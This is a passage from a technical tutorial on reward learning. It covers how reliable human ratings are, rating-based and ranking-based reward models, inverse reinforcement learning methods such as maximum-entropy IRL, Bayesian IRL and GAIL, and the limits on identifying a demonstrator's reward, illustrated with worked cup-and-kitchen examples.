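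Knox and Stone's remedy, besides a low discount factor, was to restart the task after each success so that it never ended. A constant surplus then adds the same amount to every policy's return, so the best policy stays the same.

They rejected a simpler fix, which is to make every score negative so that the agent learns to finish quickly. This works only if every ending is a success. If breaking the cup also ends the task, the quickest way for the robot to stop losing points is to drop it. Another option is to keep giving the agent rewards after it reaches the goal, but they did not test this separately.

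Trainers can also adapt their feedback. When γ was 0.99 or 1 in the grid world, most people gave more criticism than praise, and one trainer in the γ = 0.9 group reported that only the punishment key seemed to work. Half of the mostly critical trainers still created a positive loop.

COACH avoids the problem because it never adds up future scores. Adding the same amount to the score of every action in a state also doesn't change the average direction of its updates. But it can still learn the wrong behavior if a trainer praises some actions too much and others not at all.

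### Scoring the same clip twice

*From "Thumbs Up" to "10 out of 10"* (Yu, Aronson and colleagues, 2023) tested how reliable a single score is by having 90 crowdworkers watch 200 three-second clips of a robot arm trying to press a button. Half marked each clip good or bad, and the other half gave it a number from 0 to 10. Unknown to them, the second hundred clips repeated the first hundred in the same order.

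| Type of score | What counted as agreement | Average self-agreement | Agreement by pure chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good or bad | Same answer | 76.3% | 50% |
| 0 to 10 | Same number | 25.2% | 9% |
| 0 to 10 | Within 1 | 58.2% | 26% |
| 0 to 10 | Within 2 | 77.7% | 40% |

With a tolerance of 2, the gap between the two types of score disappears. A tolerance makes agreement easier, so the last column gives the agreement rate for someone who picks every answer at random with equal probability. Relative to that rate, the scale with a tolerance of 2 was no less consistent than the good-or-bad scores. Real people favour some answers over others, so chance agreement is higher than this for both groups.

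People's standards also drifted. For 74 of the 90 people, the average score moved noticeably between the two halves, up in 48 cases and down in 26. The robot did exactly the same things in both halves, so this shift, unlike the one in the dog study, can't be a response to a change in behaviour. The change was statistically significant for 27 of the 45 people who used numbers and 15 of the 45 who used good or bad. On average, the scores of a person who used numbers differed significantly from those of 84% of the others in that group, compared with 58% in the group that used good or bad.

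Yu and colleagues also checked how well the scores matched the quantities different algorithms treat them as, including TAMER's long-term value and COACH's advantage. They found no significant difference between the two types of score on any of these measures. Scoring with numbers took hardly any longer, at just under 30 minutes compared with just over 29.

### STEADY

If people use a scale differently, an algorithm can try to learn what each person's numbers mean. Yu and colleagues' method, STEADY (Stabilizing Teacher Assessment Dynamics), sorts a trainer's scores into two groups, one for praise and one for criticism:

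1. It splits the first 20 scores at their average.
2. It tries each new score in both groups and puts it in the one that leaves the groups further apart.
3. It gives the score a weight, which is larger if the score lies on the far side of its group, away from the other group.
4. If a score falls within the normal range of both groups, it moves borderline scores between them to reduce the overlap.

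The agent then learns from the label, +1 or −1, multiplied by the weight. The second step uses the Wasserstein distance, which equals the gap between the two groups' averages when one group lies entirely above the other. Suppose a strict trainer's groups are 7, 8, 9 and 2, 3, 4, and the next score is a 7. The gap is 4.75 if the 7 counts as praise and 4.00 if it counts as criticism, so it is labeled praise because that gives the larger gap. For a generous trainer with groups 9, 9, 10 and 6, 7, 7, the gaps are 2.08 and 2.58, so the same score is labeled criticism.

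Yu and colleagues trained a TAMER agent on each person's scores and ran it on the real robot, where the total reward could range from −50 to 14. Agents trained on numeric scores rescaled with STEADY scored 4.22 points higher on average than agents trained on good-or-bad labels, and 5.12 points higher than agents trained on the raw numbers minus 5. So without rescaling, the numeric scale brought no benefit over good-or-bad labels. Splitting the numbers at 5, or at the average of recent scores, didn't help much either. These results come from one easy task and the same scores that motivated the method, and Yu and colleagues did not study drift over longer periods.

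### Grades as ordered categories

Yu and colleagues note that the step from 3 to 5 may not mean the same to a person as the step from 5 to 7. Training a model to predict the number itself treats the two steps as equal. Statisticians usually treat such answers as ordered categories instead. They assume that each answer reflects a hidden quantity, here the return of a clip, and that cutpoints divide its range into grades. They estimate the cutpoints from the data, so "OK" can cover a wide range of returns and "good" a narrow one.

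*Rating-Based Reinforcement Learning* (White, Wu and colleagues, 2024) uses a version of this. A person watches one short clip at a time and grades it, for example as bad, OK or good. The reward model predicts a return for each clip, and the method rescales these returns to run from 0 to 1. It then sets the cutpoints so that each grade covers as many clips as the person gave that grade, which means a strict grader and a generous one get different cutpoints. If the person graded four clips bad, four OK and two good, the first cutpoint goes halfway between the fourth- and fifth-lowest predicted returns, and the second halfway between the eighth and ninth.

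For a clip with rescaled return R, the probability of grade i is proportional to

exp(−k·(R − Bᵢ)·(R − Bᵢ₊₁))

where Bᵢ and Bᵢ₊₁ are the cutpoints on either side of that grade, and a larger k means a more reliable grader. Suppose the cutpoints are 0.3 and 0.8, the ends of the scale are 0 and 1, and k = 10. A clip with R = 0.5 then has a 15% chance of being graded bad, 76% OK and 9% good. Training adjusts the reward model to make the grades that people actually gave as probable as possible.

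*Multi-Task Reward Learning from Human Ratings* (2025) argues that this training method ignores the order of the grades, and also tries predicting the grade as a number. The objection seems overstated, because the cutpoints encode the order. When a person grades a clip "good", the penalty (the negative logarithm of the probability) is 2.4 if the clip has R = 0.5 and 6.7 if it has R = 0.1, so the penalty is larger for a larger miss.

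The best number of grades to offer is less clear. One of the researchers graded clips of a simulated running robot on scales of 2 to 8 grades and trained three agents with each scale. Scales with 3 to 7 grades worked better than those with 2 or 8. When a computer generated the grades, scales with more grades helped on a walking task but hurt on a task with a four-legged robot.

White and colleagues also ran a study in which 20 people each spent 30 minutes grading clips and 30 minutes comparing pairs. Agents trained on grades did about as well as those trained on comparisons, or better. Grades did clearly better on both tasks with a measurable goal only when the researchers looked at the best three of the seven people on each task, which is weak evidence. People found grading less demanding and less frustrating, though they liked the two methods equally. The study used only two grades, good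 and bad, so it compared judging clips one at a time with judging them in pairs, and provides little evidence about finer scales.

An agent can learn from grades that two clips are both bad, which it can't learn from a comparison. But grades don't rank clips within the same category, and White and colleagues suggest using comparisons for that later in training.

### Learning only the order

Kharyal, Muslimani and Taylor (2026), in *Reward Learning through Ranking Mean Squared Error*, do without cutpoints. They object that Rating-Based RL pulls all clips with the same grade towards one predicted return near the middle of that grade's range, even if some are better than others. (For the lowest and highest grades, the formula actually pulls towards the ends of the scale.) Their method, R4, asks only that clips with higher grades get higher returns. It picks one clip from each grade, ranks the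 clips by predicted return, and computes

loss = (1/n)·Σ (rank − grade)²

where n is the number of grades. Suppose three clips have the grades 0, 1 and 2, and the reward model predicts returns of 4.0, 2.5 and 6.1. Their ranks are 1, 0 and 2, so the loss is (1 + 1 + 0)/3 = 0.67. It falls to zero as soon as the second clip's return rises above the first's and stays below the third's. Since ordinary ranks jump from one whole number to the next, a small change to the model usually has no effect on them, which leaves the training algorithm without a direction. R4 therefore uses smoothed ranks.

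Kharyal and colleagues prove that the reward functions with the lowest loss are exactly those that put all the grades in the right order. The person's true reward function is always among them, which is not guaranteed for Rating-Based RL. The proof assumes that people never make grading mistakes, but Yu and colleagues' crowdworkers gave the same clip the same number only a quarter of the time.

The tests with imperfect graders are encouraging but small. Eight people each graded 100 clips in one or both of two simulated robot tasks and chose how many grades to use. They used between 4 and 12, sometimes with only one clip in a grade, and often gave different grades to clips that scored about the same on the task's own reward. Agents trained with R4 learned faster and reached higher returns than agents trained with Rating-Based RL on the same grades, and did nearly as well as R4 agents trained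 on error-free simulated grades. Letting people choose the number of grades may have favoured R4, because Rating-Based RL performs worse with too many or too few grades.

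## How is a reward inferred from demonstrations?

A demonstration of someone carrying a cup from the table to the dishwasher records where they went and what they did, but it contains no scores. An inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) algorithm searches for a reward function that would explain this behaviour, and an agent can then train on that reward.

Copying the demonstrator's actions directly would be simpler than inferring a reward. In behavioural cloning, supervised learning fits a policy to the demonstrator's states and actions, without a reward or any practice. The survey by Zhang and colleagues describes a drone that learned to follow a forest trail from images taken by cameras on a hiker, labelled with the direction the hiker walked. The main weakness is that errors compound. A drone that drifts off the trail sees views the hiker never recorded, makes worse choices there and drifts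 further. An agent with a reward function can instead work out what to do in situations the demonstrator never met.

### The condition a reward must satisfy

Ng and Russell, in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (2000), began with an idealised case in which the expert acts optimally and the algorithm knows the expert's whole policy and the probability that each action leads from one state to another. They then worked out which reward functions would make that policy optimal.

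Let R be the list of rewards, one for each state. Let P_E be the table of transition probabilities when the agent acts as the expert does, and P_a the same table for some other action a. The value of each state under the expert's policy is its own reward plus the discounted value of what follows, V = R + γ·P_E·V, which gives V = (I − γ·P_E)⁻¹·R, where I is the identity matrix. The expert's action is the best one if it leads, on average, to states at least as valuable as any other action would. So for every action a and in every state,

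(P_E − P_a)·(I − γ·P_E)⁻¹·R ≥ 0

The expert's policy is optimal if this holds, and only if it holds.

Suppose the kitchen has just two states, cup on the table and cup in the dishwasher. One action puts or keeps the cup in the dishwasher, and the other puts or keeps it on the table. The expert always chooses the dishwasher. The inequality then reduces to

R(dishwasher) − R(table) ≥ 0

Rewards of 10 and 0 satisfy this condition, and so do 0 and −50. Rewards of 0 and 0 also satisfy it, because when nothing earns a reward, every policy is equally good and the expert's is among the best. For the same reason, a reward of zero everywhere satisfies the condition in any task, although an agent can learn nothing from it.

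Ng and Russell therefore had to add criteria of their own, which The Gradient's *Learning from humans* (2018) explains. They preferred rewards that put a wide gap between the expert's action and the next best one, and they preferred small rewards, ideally zero in most states. A standard method called linear programming can find the reward that maximises

(sum of the gaps over all states) − λ·(sum of the absolute rewards)

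subject to the inequality above and a limit on the size of any reward. λ sets how strongly the method favours small rewards. In the two-state kitchen, with a limit of 10, any λ below 2 gives rewards of 10 for the dishwasher and −10 for the table. Any λ above 2 gives zero for both. The demonstration settles only which state is better, and the numbers come from the designer's choices of limit and penalty.

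Komanduru and Honorio (2019), in *On the Correctness and Sample Complexity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, rule out the zero reward directly by requiring the left side of each inequality to be at least 1 instead of at least 0. They then pick the smallest rewards that qualify. The transition probabilities usually have to be estimated from data. Given enough observed transitions, their method still finds a reward under which the expert's policy is optimal, provided that some reward makes the expert's action strictly best in every state. The number of transitions required grows roughly with the square of the number of states.

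### Matching features instead of finding the reward

Motorway driving has too many states for anyone to list a reward for each, and an expert's recordings cover only a few of them. Ng and Russell's version for recorded trajectories, and the method Abbeel and Ng developed from it in 2004, therefore describe each state by a short list of features, φ(s), such as whether the car is in the right lane or has just hit something. Both assume the reward is a weighted sum of these features, R(s) = w·φ(s), with unknown weights w.

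The return of a policy then depends only on its feature expectations, the average discounted amount of each feature that it collects:

μ(π) = E[φ(s₀) + γ·φ(s₁) + γ²·φ(s₂) + …]

The expected return is w·μ(π). If the agent's feature expectations are within a distance ε of the expert's, its return is within ε of the expert's for any weights w of length 1 or less. The agent can therefore do nearly as well as the expert without anyone learning the weights.

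The algorithm searches for such a policy in a loop:

1. Start with any policy and compute its feature expectations.
2. Find the weights under which the expert beats every policy found so far by the widest margin.
3. If that margin is ε or less, stop.
4. Otherwise use reinforcement learning to find the best policy for those weights, add it to the list and return to step 2.

In the cup example from the beginning, the features are "cup delivered" and "cup broken", each equal to 1 on the step when it happens. The expert walks, so their feature expectations are 0.9⁴ ≈ 0.66 for delivery and 0 for breakage. Suppose the first policy is to run.

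| Round | Weight on delivery | Weight on breakage | Best policy | Delivery collected | Breakage collected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | – | – | Run | 0.73 | 0.08 |
| 1 | −0.67 | −0.74 | Stand still | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.11 | −0.99 | Walk | 0.66 | 0 |

The algorithm first infers, wrongly, that the expert dislikes deliveries, because running scores slightly higher on deliveries than walking by getting there sooner. The best policy under that guess is to do nothing, which reveals the mistake, and the next weights produce the expert's behaviour. These weights make a breakage nine times as bad as a delivery is good, while the original reward made it five times as bad. Abbeel and Ng say that their guarantee covers the agent's performance, not the recovered reward.

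The loop generally ends with a list of policies. The designer can watch them and pick one, or the agent can choose among them at random at the start of each run, with probabilities that make the average feature expectations match the expert's.

Abbeel and Ng also calculated how many demonstrations are enough to estimate the expert's feature expectations. With k features, a number m of demonstrations suffices if

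m ≥ 2k / (ε·(1 − γ))² · ln(2k/δ)

where δ is the accepted probability of failure. The number of states doesn't appear in the formula, so a larger world doesn't by itself require more demonstrations. But the guarantee is very cautious. For 15 features, an error of at most a tenth of the largest possible return, and 95% certainty, it asks for about 19,000 demonstrations.

The experiments needed far fewer demonstrations. In a grid of 128 by 128 cells, where 30% of moves went in a random direction, the learner came close to the expert's performance after a few demonstrations. A learner that copied the expert's action in cells covered by the demonstrations and moved at random elsewhere needed many more.

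In a driving simulator, the algorithm learned each of five driving styles from a single two-minute demonstration. The car travelled faster than all the other traffic and could change lanes or leave the road. One of the researchers demonstrated the styles, which included "nice" driving, avoiding collisions and preferring the right lane, and "nasty" driving, hitting as many cars as possible. After 30 iterations of the algorithm, the researchers chose a policy for each style by inspection. In the nice style, the demonstrator and the learned policy both spent 60% of the time in the right lane, the demonstrator with no collisions and the policy with almost none. In the nasty style, the demonstrator was in collision 12% of the time and the policy 13%, though the policy spent less time in the middle lane (32% against 47%). The inferred reward gave collisions a negative weight for the nice style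 and a positive weight for the nasty one. All 15 features described lanes or the distance to the nearest car, so the researchers had already told the algorithm what might matter.

### Maximum-entropy IRL

People are less consistent than the optimal expert in the theory. Suppose someone crosses a yard by one of two routes that differ only in a single muddy cell, and takes the dry route on 8 of 10 trips. The best policy always avoids the mud if its weight is negative and always goes through it if the weight is positive. No weight makes an 8-to-2 split the only best policy. Abbeel and Ng's method can reproduce the split by mixing the two policies, but in larger problems many different mixtures match the same features, and the method has no basis for choosing among them.

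Ziebart, Maas and colleagues (2008), in *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, chose among them by a general principle. Of all the probability distributions over trajectories that match the expert's average features, they took the one with the highest entropy, meaning the one that is otherwise as noncommittal as possible. When actions have certain outcomes, the probability of a trajectory τ is then

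P(τ) = exp(w·f(τ)) / Z

Here f(τ) is the sum of the features along the trajectory, so w·f(τ) is its total reward. Z is the sum of the exponentials over all possible trajectories. This is the Boltzmann formula again, with β = 1 and whole trajectories as the options.

To fit the weights, the algorithm makes the recorded trajectories as probable as possible. The direction in which to change the weights turns out to be very simple:

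gradient = average features in the demonstrations − average features that the model expects

In the yard, the only feature that differs is mud, which is 1 on the muddy route and 0 on the dry one. If w is the weight on mud, the model expects the person to take the muddy route with probability exp(w)/(1 + exp(w)). At w = 0 that is 50%, while the demonstrations show 20%, so the gradient is 0.2 − 0.5 = −0.3. A step of that size moves the weight to −0.3, where the model expects mud on 43% of trips and the gradient is −0.23. The weight keeps falling until the model also expects 20%, which happens at

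w = ln(0.2/0.8) = −ln 4 ≈ −1.39

The two trips through the mud are useful because they show how much the person minds it. If the person had avoided the mud on all ten trips, the gradient would never reach zero and the weight would fall without limit. Ziebart and colleagues used a training procedure that limits the size of the weights, which also guards against this.

A real map has too many routes to list, so Ziebart and colleagues used an algorithm that makes two passes over the map instead. The first pass works backwards from the destination and computes, for each state, the sum of the exponentials of the rewards of all routes from there to the destination. An action's share of this sum is its probability. The second pass works forwards from the start, using these probabilities to compute how often the person is expected to visit each state, and adds up the states' features, weighted by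 the expected visits. When actions have uncertain outcomes, the method is approximate, because it assumes that chance has little effect on what people choose.

### What taxi drivers prefer

Ziebart and colleagues tested the method on GPS recordings from 25 taxi drivers in Pittsburgh, who covered more than 100,000 miles in 12 weeks. They split the recordings into about 13,000 trips and discarded roughly 30% as too short, too noisy or too full of loops. They trained on one fifth of the remaining trips and tested on the other 7,403. The road map had over 300,000 segments, and its 22 features included the miles on each type of road and the number of left turns.

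Given the start and end of each test trip, the models had to predict the route:

| Model | Average share of distance predicted correctly | Trips at least 90% correct |
|---|---|---|
| Fastest route, estimated from road speeds | 72.4% | 43.1% |
| Maximum-margin planning | 75.3% | 46.6% |
| Action-by-action model, cheapest route | 77.7% | 50.8% |
| Maximum-entropy IRL | 78.8% | 53.0% |

Maximum-margin planning looks for a reward under which the recorded routes score clearly higher than all others, and it works poorly when drivers are inconsistent. The action-by-action model applies the Boltzmann formula to each turn separately. Maximum-entropy IRL did better than both by a statistically significant margin, but a rule that ignores drivers' habits and picks the fastest route already matched most of the distance in the recorded routes.

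The action-by-action model can give equally good routes different probabilities. Suppose three equally good routes lead to the station. One leaves from the first junction, and the other two share a road before they split. At the first junction, the model gives each road a probability of 50%, so the separate route gets 50% and the other two get 25% each. The maximum-entropy model gives each route a third.

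### Bayesian IRL

With only ten trips across the yard, the estimate of −1.39 is uncertain. A person who doesn't mind mud at all might still avoid it eight times by chance. Ramachandran and Amir, in *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2007), had already proposed computing a probability for every possible reward function instead of picking one. They start with a prior, which says how plausible each reward function is before anyone has seen the demonstrations, and update it by Bayes' rule:

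P(R | demonstrations) ∝ P(R) · exp(α·Σ Q*(s, a))

The sum runs over the expert's recorded actions. Q*(s, a) is the return from taking action a in state s and acting optimally afterwards, under the reward R, and α is how much the designer trusts the expert to choose well. (The full probability of each action also divides by the sum over the actions available in that state, as in any Boltzmann formula.)

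Suppose the weight on mud can only be 0, −1.39 or −3, each equally likely at first, and α = 1. After eight dry trips and two muddy ones, the probabilities are:

| Weight on mud | Chance of a muddy trip | Probability before | Probability after |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 33.3% | 10.6% |
| −1.39 | 20% | 33.3% | 72.8% |
| −3 | 4.7% | 33.3% | 16.6% |

An agent acting on this distribution should use the average reward, here a weight of −1.51. Ramachandran and Amir proved that the best policy for the average reward has the smallest expected loss over the distribution. This holds because the return of any fixed policy is a weighted sum of the rewards.

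The prior replaces Ng and Russell's tie-breaking rules. A designer who expects most states to have no reward can choose a prior concentrated near zero, and one who expects a few goal states can choose a prior that favours very high and very low rewards. Ng and Russell's original algorithm returns the most probable reward under one such prior, if the expert is optimal and the whole policy is known.

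Except in tiny problems, the distribution is too complicated to compute exactly. Ramachandran and Amir's algorithm, PolicyWalk, instead takes a random walk through the possible reward functions. At each step it proposes a small change to the current reward function. If the new function is more probable, the algorithm always accepts it. Otherwise, it accepts it with a probability equal to the new function's probability divided by the current one's. Over time, the walk visits each reward function roughly in proportion to its probability.

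In random test problems with 10 to 1,000 states, the Bayesian model recovered the true reward more accurately than Ng and Russell's algorithm and led to better policies. The demonstrators were programs that acted somewhat suboptimally, such as a learner stopped partway through learning. The Bayesian model allows for such imperfection, which violates the older algorithm's assumptions.

### A full learning problem inside every update

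The bottleneck in all these methods is that judging a candidate reward requires working out how someone pursuing it would behave, which is itself a reinforcement-learning problem. Abbeel and Ng solved one in each of their 30 rounds. Ziebart and colleagues had to make passes over the map every time the weights changed, and a random walk requires the optimal values at every step. PolicyWalk reduces the work by starting from the best policy for the previous reward, which usually needs only small corrections after a small change in the reward.

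Each of these problems is quick to solve on a road map or a small grid, but may take a full training run for a walking robot with no exact model of its own physics. If a run takes an hour, 30 updates take a little over a day and 1,000 take about six weeks.

### GAIL

Ho and Ermon (2016), in *Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning*, questioned whether inferring a reward is necessary when the goal is only to reproduce the expert's behaviour. They proved that maximum-entropy IRL, if it may use any reward function, leads to a policy that takes each action in each state exactly as often as the expert does. An algorithm can therefore try to match those frequencies directly. Feature matching is a restricted version of this, in which only the frequencies of the chosen features have to match.

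Exact matching would fail with a small set of demonstrations, because the agent would have to avoid every situation that the expert happened not to meet. Their method, GAIL, instead measures the mismatch with a classifier, D(s, a), a neural network that estimates the probability that a given state and action came from the agent and not from the expert. Training repeats three steps:

1. The agent acts with its current policy, and the algorithm records what it does.
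2. The classifier takes one small training step towards telling the agent's records from the expert's.
3. The policy takes one small step towards a higher return, with −ln D(s, a) as the reward.

The agent thus gets more reward for behaviour that looks like the expert's. Suppose the person in the yard takes the muddy route on 20% of trips and the agent takes it on 50%. A perfect classifier gives the muddy route D = 0.5/(0.5 + 0.2) = 0.71, for a reward of 0.34, and the dry route D = 0.5/(0.5 + 0.8) = 0.38, for a reward of 0.96. The agent therefore shifts towards the dry route. Once it also takes the muddy route on 20% of trips, both routes have D = 0.5 and a reward of 0.69.

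GAIL improves the policy and classifier together and never solves a full reinforcement-learning problem for a fixed reward, so training takes about as much computation as one long run. But the final classifier gives the same reward to everything the expert does, whether or not it matters to the task, and another agent can't learn the task from it. A later variant, AIRL, restricts the form of the classifier so that a reward can be extracted from it, as Yu and colleagues explain in their survey of reward models.

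Ho and Ermon tested GAIL on nine simulated control tasks. Four of these involved making a body run, hop or walk. For those four, they gave GAIL 4 to 25 demonstrations, each with only about 50 state-action pairs. GAIL almost always reached at least 70% of the expert's performance, and it matched the expert when given the larger sets of demonstrations. For a simulated humanoid with many more joints, they used 80 to 240 demonstrations. GAIL matched the expert with 80, while behavioural cloning stayed below 60% of the expert's performance even with 240. But on a simple task in which an arm reaches for a target, behavioural cloning needed fewer demonstrations than GAIL.

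GAIL needed few demonstrations, but it needed a great deal of practice in the simulator, while cloning needs none. The conditions were also unusually favourable. The expert was a program that had learned the task from a hand-written reward, and it had the same simulated body as the learner, so the learner could reproduce every demonstrated movement exactly. A robot may not be able to do the same when a person shows it how to carry a cup, because its arms are different from the person's.

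### Avoiding the inner loop while keeping the reward

Designers who want the reward itself, or a measure of how uncertain it is, can also avoid the repeated learning problem. Finding optimal values from a reward is slow, but the reverse is quick. If the values are known, each reward is a simple difference:

R(s, a) = Q*(s, a) − γ·(expected value of the best action in the next state)

In the cup example, the first step towards the dishwasher has a value of 6.56, and the best next action has a value of 7.29. The reward for the first step is therefore 6.56 − 0.9 × 7.29 = 0, which is correct. *Walking the Values in Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) uses this calculation to get rewards from values, so its random walk can go through possible values instead of possible rewards. Each step of the walk then takes so little computation that the algorithm can also compute which direction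 makes the demonstrations more probable, and propose better moves. The method scaled better than PolicyWalk on problems with a limited number of states, and it also works when states vary continuously, as a robot's joint angles do.

Neural networks can replace the random walk altogether. Baur, Metz and colleagues (2026), in *MAVRL*, train two networks at once, building on a 2021 method called AVRIL. One takes a state and an action and outputs a mean and a variance for the reward, so it expresses how uncertain the reward is. The other predicts the value Q of each action. Three penalties shape the training:

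- The first is large if the predicted values make the expert's recorded actions improbable.
- The second is large if the reward distribution strays far from the prior, a normal distribution around zero.
- The third is large if the predicted values don't fit the predicted rewards, according to the equation above.

The third penalty replaces the inner loop. The algorithm adjusts rewards and values together, a little at every step, until they agree, instead of computing the right values from scratch for each new reward. This makes Bayesian IRL practical for continuous control tasks, whereas sampling had been limited to small problems. The algorithm can also learn one reward from several kinds of feedback, since each kind only needs its own formula for how probable the person's response is. In benchmarks with simulated feedback, which included continuous control, rewards inferred jointly from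 demonstrations, comparisons, ratings and emergency stops did better than rewards inferred from one kind alone. The resulting policies also performed better when the researchers changed the environment.

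## What do demonstrations leave undecided about the reward?

Suppose the dry route across the yard is also always the shaded one. Someone who takes it on 8 of 10 trips may dislike mud, like shade, or both. In the maximum-entropy model, the choice depends only on the difference between the two routes' rewards, so with one weight for mud and one for shade, the trips show only that

w_mud − w_shade = −1.39

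Weights of −1.39 for mud and 0 for shade fit the trips, and so do 0 and 1.39. Even 5 and 6.39 fit, although they mean that the person likes mud. A million more trips would give a more precise estimate of the mud weight minus the shade weight, which is −1.39 in all three pairs, but wouldn't determine either weight. In another yard, where the muddy route is the shaded one, a robot with the first pair of weights would avoid the mud and a robot with the second would walk through it.

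### Rewards that fit the same behaviour

Some ambiguities, such as the scale of the reward, remain whatever the features are. If the expert is optimal, rewards of 10 for a delivered cup and −50 for a broken one explain the same behaviour as rewards of 1 and −5. If the expert is Boltzmann-rational, doubling every reward and halving β leaves the predicted behaviour unchanged. The scale rarely matters, because an agent that maximises the return behaves the same way at any scale.

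Demonstrations also can't show whether the expert's reward includes a potential-based shaping term, γ·Φ(s′) − Φ(s), where Φ is the potential, s the current state and s′ the next. This is because adding such a term never changes the best policy, as Ng, Harada and Russell proved in 1999.

Demonstrations also provide little information about the reward in states the expert avoids. Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, show that if the expert is optimal, the reward in unvisited states can be almost anything, as long as it doesn't make going there better than what the expert did. A Boltzmann-rational expert occasionally tries every action, so with unlimited data the only unvisited states are those that can't be reached. *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) extends the results on shaping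 and unvisited states to continuous states and actions.

### Counting the missing numbers

Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, worked out exactly how much of the reward is left undecided when the expert follows a version of the Boltzmann formula. A task with n states and k actions has n·k rewards, one for each action in each state. The expert's policy provides only n·(k − 1) independent numbers, because the probabilities in each state must add up to 1. That leaves n numbers undecided, one per state.

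These free numbers are the values of the states. Pick any value v(s) for each state, and exactly one reward function gives those values and also explains the expert's behaviour:

R(s, a) = λ·ln π(a | s) + v(s) − γ·(expected v of the next state)

Here π(a | s) is the probability that the expert takes action a in state s, and λ is 1/β. Take the kitchen with two states, cup on the table and cup in the dishwasher. Suppose someone chooses the dishwasher 80% of the time in either state, with γ = 0.9 and λ = 1. Two of the possible reward functions are:

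| Action | How often | Reward if both states have value 0 | Reward if the dishwasher has value 10 and the table 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Put the cup in the dishwasher | 80% | −0.22 | −9.22 |
| Leave it on the table | 20% | −1.61 | −1.61 |
| Leave it in the dishwasher | 80% | −0.22 | 0.78 |
| Take it out | 20% | −1.61 | 8.39 |

In the last column, putting the cup away has a reward of −9.22 and taking it out has a reward of 8.39. The person still usually puts it away, because having it in the dishwasher is worth 10 from then on.

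The two rewards predict different behavior if the person is less patient. Someone with γ = 0, who cares only about the next reward, would put the cup away 80% of the time under the first reward and about once in 2,000 times under the second. Cao and colleagues prove more generally that if two experts have the same reward but different discount factors, or act in sufficiently different environments, their policies together determine the reward up to an added constant. However, the algorithm requires both discount factors as inputs, and if the two situations are too similar, small errors in the estimated policies become large errors in the reward.

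Another way to resolve the ambiguity is to restrict the reward in advance. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) explains that if the reward depends only on the state, demonstrations in a single environment can determine it up to a constant, but only for certain transition probabilities. *Efficient Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning and Dynamic Discrete Choice Models* (2025) adds a normalisation rule that selects one reward from all those that fit. *Efficient Reward Identification In Max Entropy Reinforcement Learning* (2025) favours rewards with a simple structure, such as zeros in most places. Rules like these always produce a single reward, but it is the expert's only if the expert's reward satisfies the rule.

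### When the ambiguity matters

A designer may not need the expert's exact reward. Skalse and colleagues ask whether all the rewards that fit the data lead to the same result. These rewards usually do if the agent will work in the environment where the expert was observed, since every reward that fits an optimal expert's policy has the same best policies. The results may differ if the environment changes.

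Suppose that delivering a cup at a run breaks it one time in ten. With rewards of 10 for a delivery and −50 for a breakage, running earns 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 50 = 4 on average. Rewards of 0 for a delivery at a run and 40 for a breakage also average 4, so both pairs fit any demonstration in this kitchen equally well. But in a kitchen where running breaks half the cups, the first pair averages −20 and the second +20. Skalse and colleagues prove that wherever the new environment's transition probabilities differ from the old ones, an action's average reward can be any number. The result holds only if the reward can depend on the next state, as a reward for breakages does.

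Demonstrations in several environments can remove much of this ambiguity, if the environments are well chosen. Larian, Lin and colleagues (2026) prove in *Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning* that even unlimited feedback in one environment can leave the reward undetermined, because some trade-offs never come up there. They generated 50 layouts of a grid world and held out ten for testing. An algorithm picked the layouts and demonstrations that would rule out the most wrong rewards. It needed only 4.3 layouts on average, and the inferred rewards led to optimal behaviour in the held-out layouts. The same number of demonstrations picked at random covered slightly more layouts, 5.2 on average, but led to clearly worse behaviour. However, the algorithm made its choices using the true reward, which a designer normally doesn't know.

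The reward may not have to be fully determined to transfer to new environments. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a 2022 proof that a partly determined reward can transfer if the transition matrices of the training environments are linearly independent.

### Goals and mistakes

All these results assume that the algorithm knows how the person turns goals into actions. Without that knowledge, different goals can explain the same behavior. Someone who runs with cups and breaks one in ten may want to deliver them but underestimate the risk, may like the sound of breaking china but be bad at breaking it, or may not care whether the cups break and run only from habit.

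In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) describe an explanation of a person's behaviour as a pair of a reward function R and a planner p, which turns a reward function into a policy. The planner contains all the person's skill, biases and errors. They prove that for any behaviour and any reward function, some planner turns that reward function into that behaviour, because a planner can ignore the reward and always output the observed behaviour. Demonstrations therefore cannot rule out any reward function without an assumption about the planner.

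Scientists usually deal with such problems by preferring the simplest explanation. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes the pair, and find that these absurd explanations are about as simple as any can be:

- The person wants nothing and acts as they do out of habit.
- The person gets a reward of 1 for doing exactly what they do, and always takes the action with the highest immediate reward.
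- The person gets −1 for doing exactly what they do, and always takes the action with the lowest immediate reward.

Each of these explanations is little longer than a description of the behaviour, and no explanation can be much shorter than that, because it has to reproduce the behaviour. Armstrong and Mindermann argue, but don't prove, that a realistic account would need much more information. It would have to specify, for example, how strongly an irrelevant number influences what someone will pay for chocolate, and why the effect is weaker for wine.

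Preferring simpler explanations provably can't distinguish a goal from its opposite. If a planner and a reward together explain the behaviour, so does the same reward with its sign flipped, paired with a planner that flips the sign back. The second pair is hardly more complicated than the first.

Observing the person in more environments separates mud from shade, but it can't rule out the flipped pair, which predicts the same behaviour in every environment. Asking the person doesn't settle the question by itself, because an answer is also behaviour, and someone who always acts against their own goals might answer against them too. Comparisons and other feedback help only if the designer assumes that people mostly know what they want and answer sincerely.

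The remaining reply is to assume that people are roughly rational, as every algorithm in the previous section does. Armstrong and Mindermann agree that some such assumption is necessary, and call it normative because it can't come from observation alone. They point out that people judge each other's goals and mistakes all the time and often agree, so people must already share such assumptions. IRL is therefore usable, but its accuracy is limited by how well it models the person.

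### Wrong models of the demonstrator

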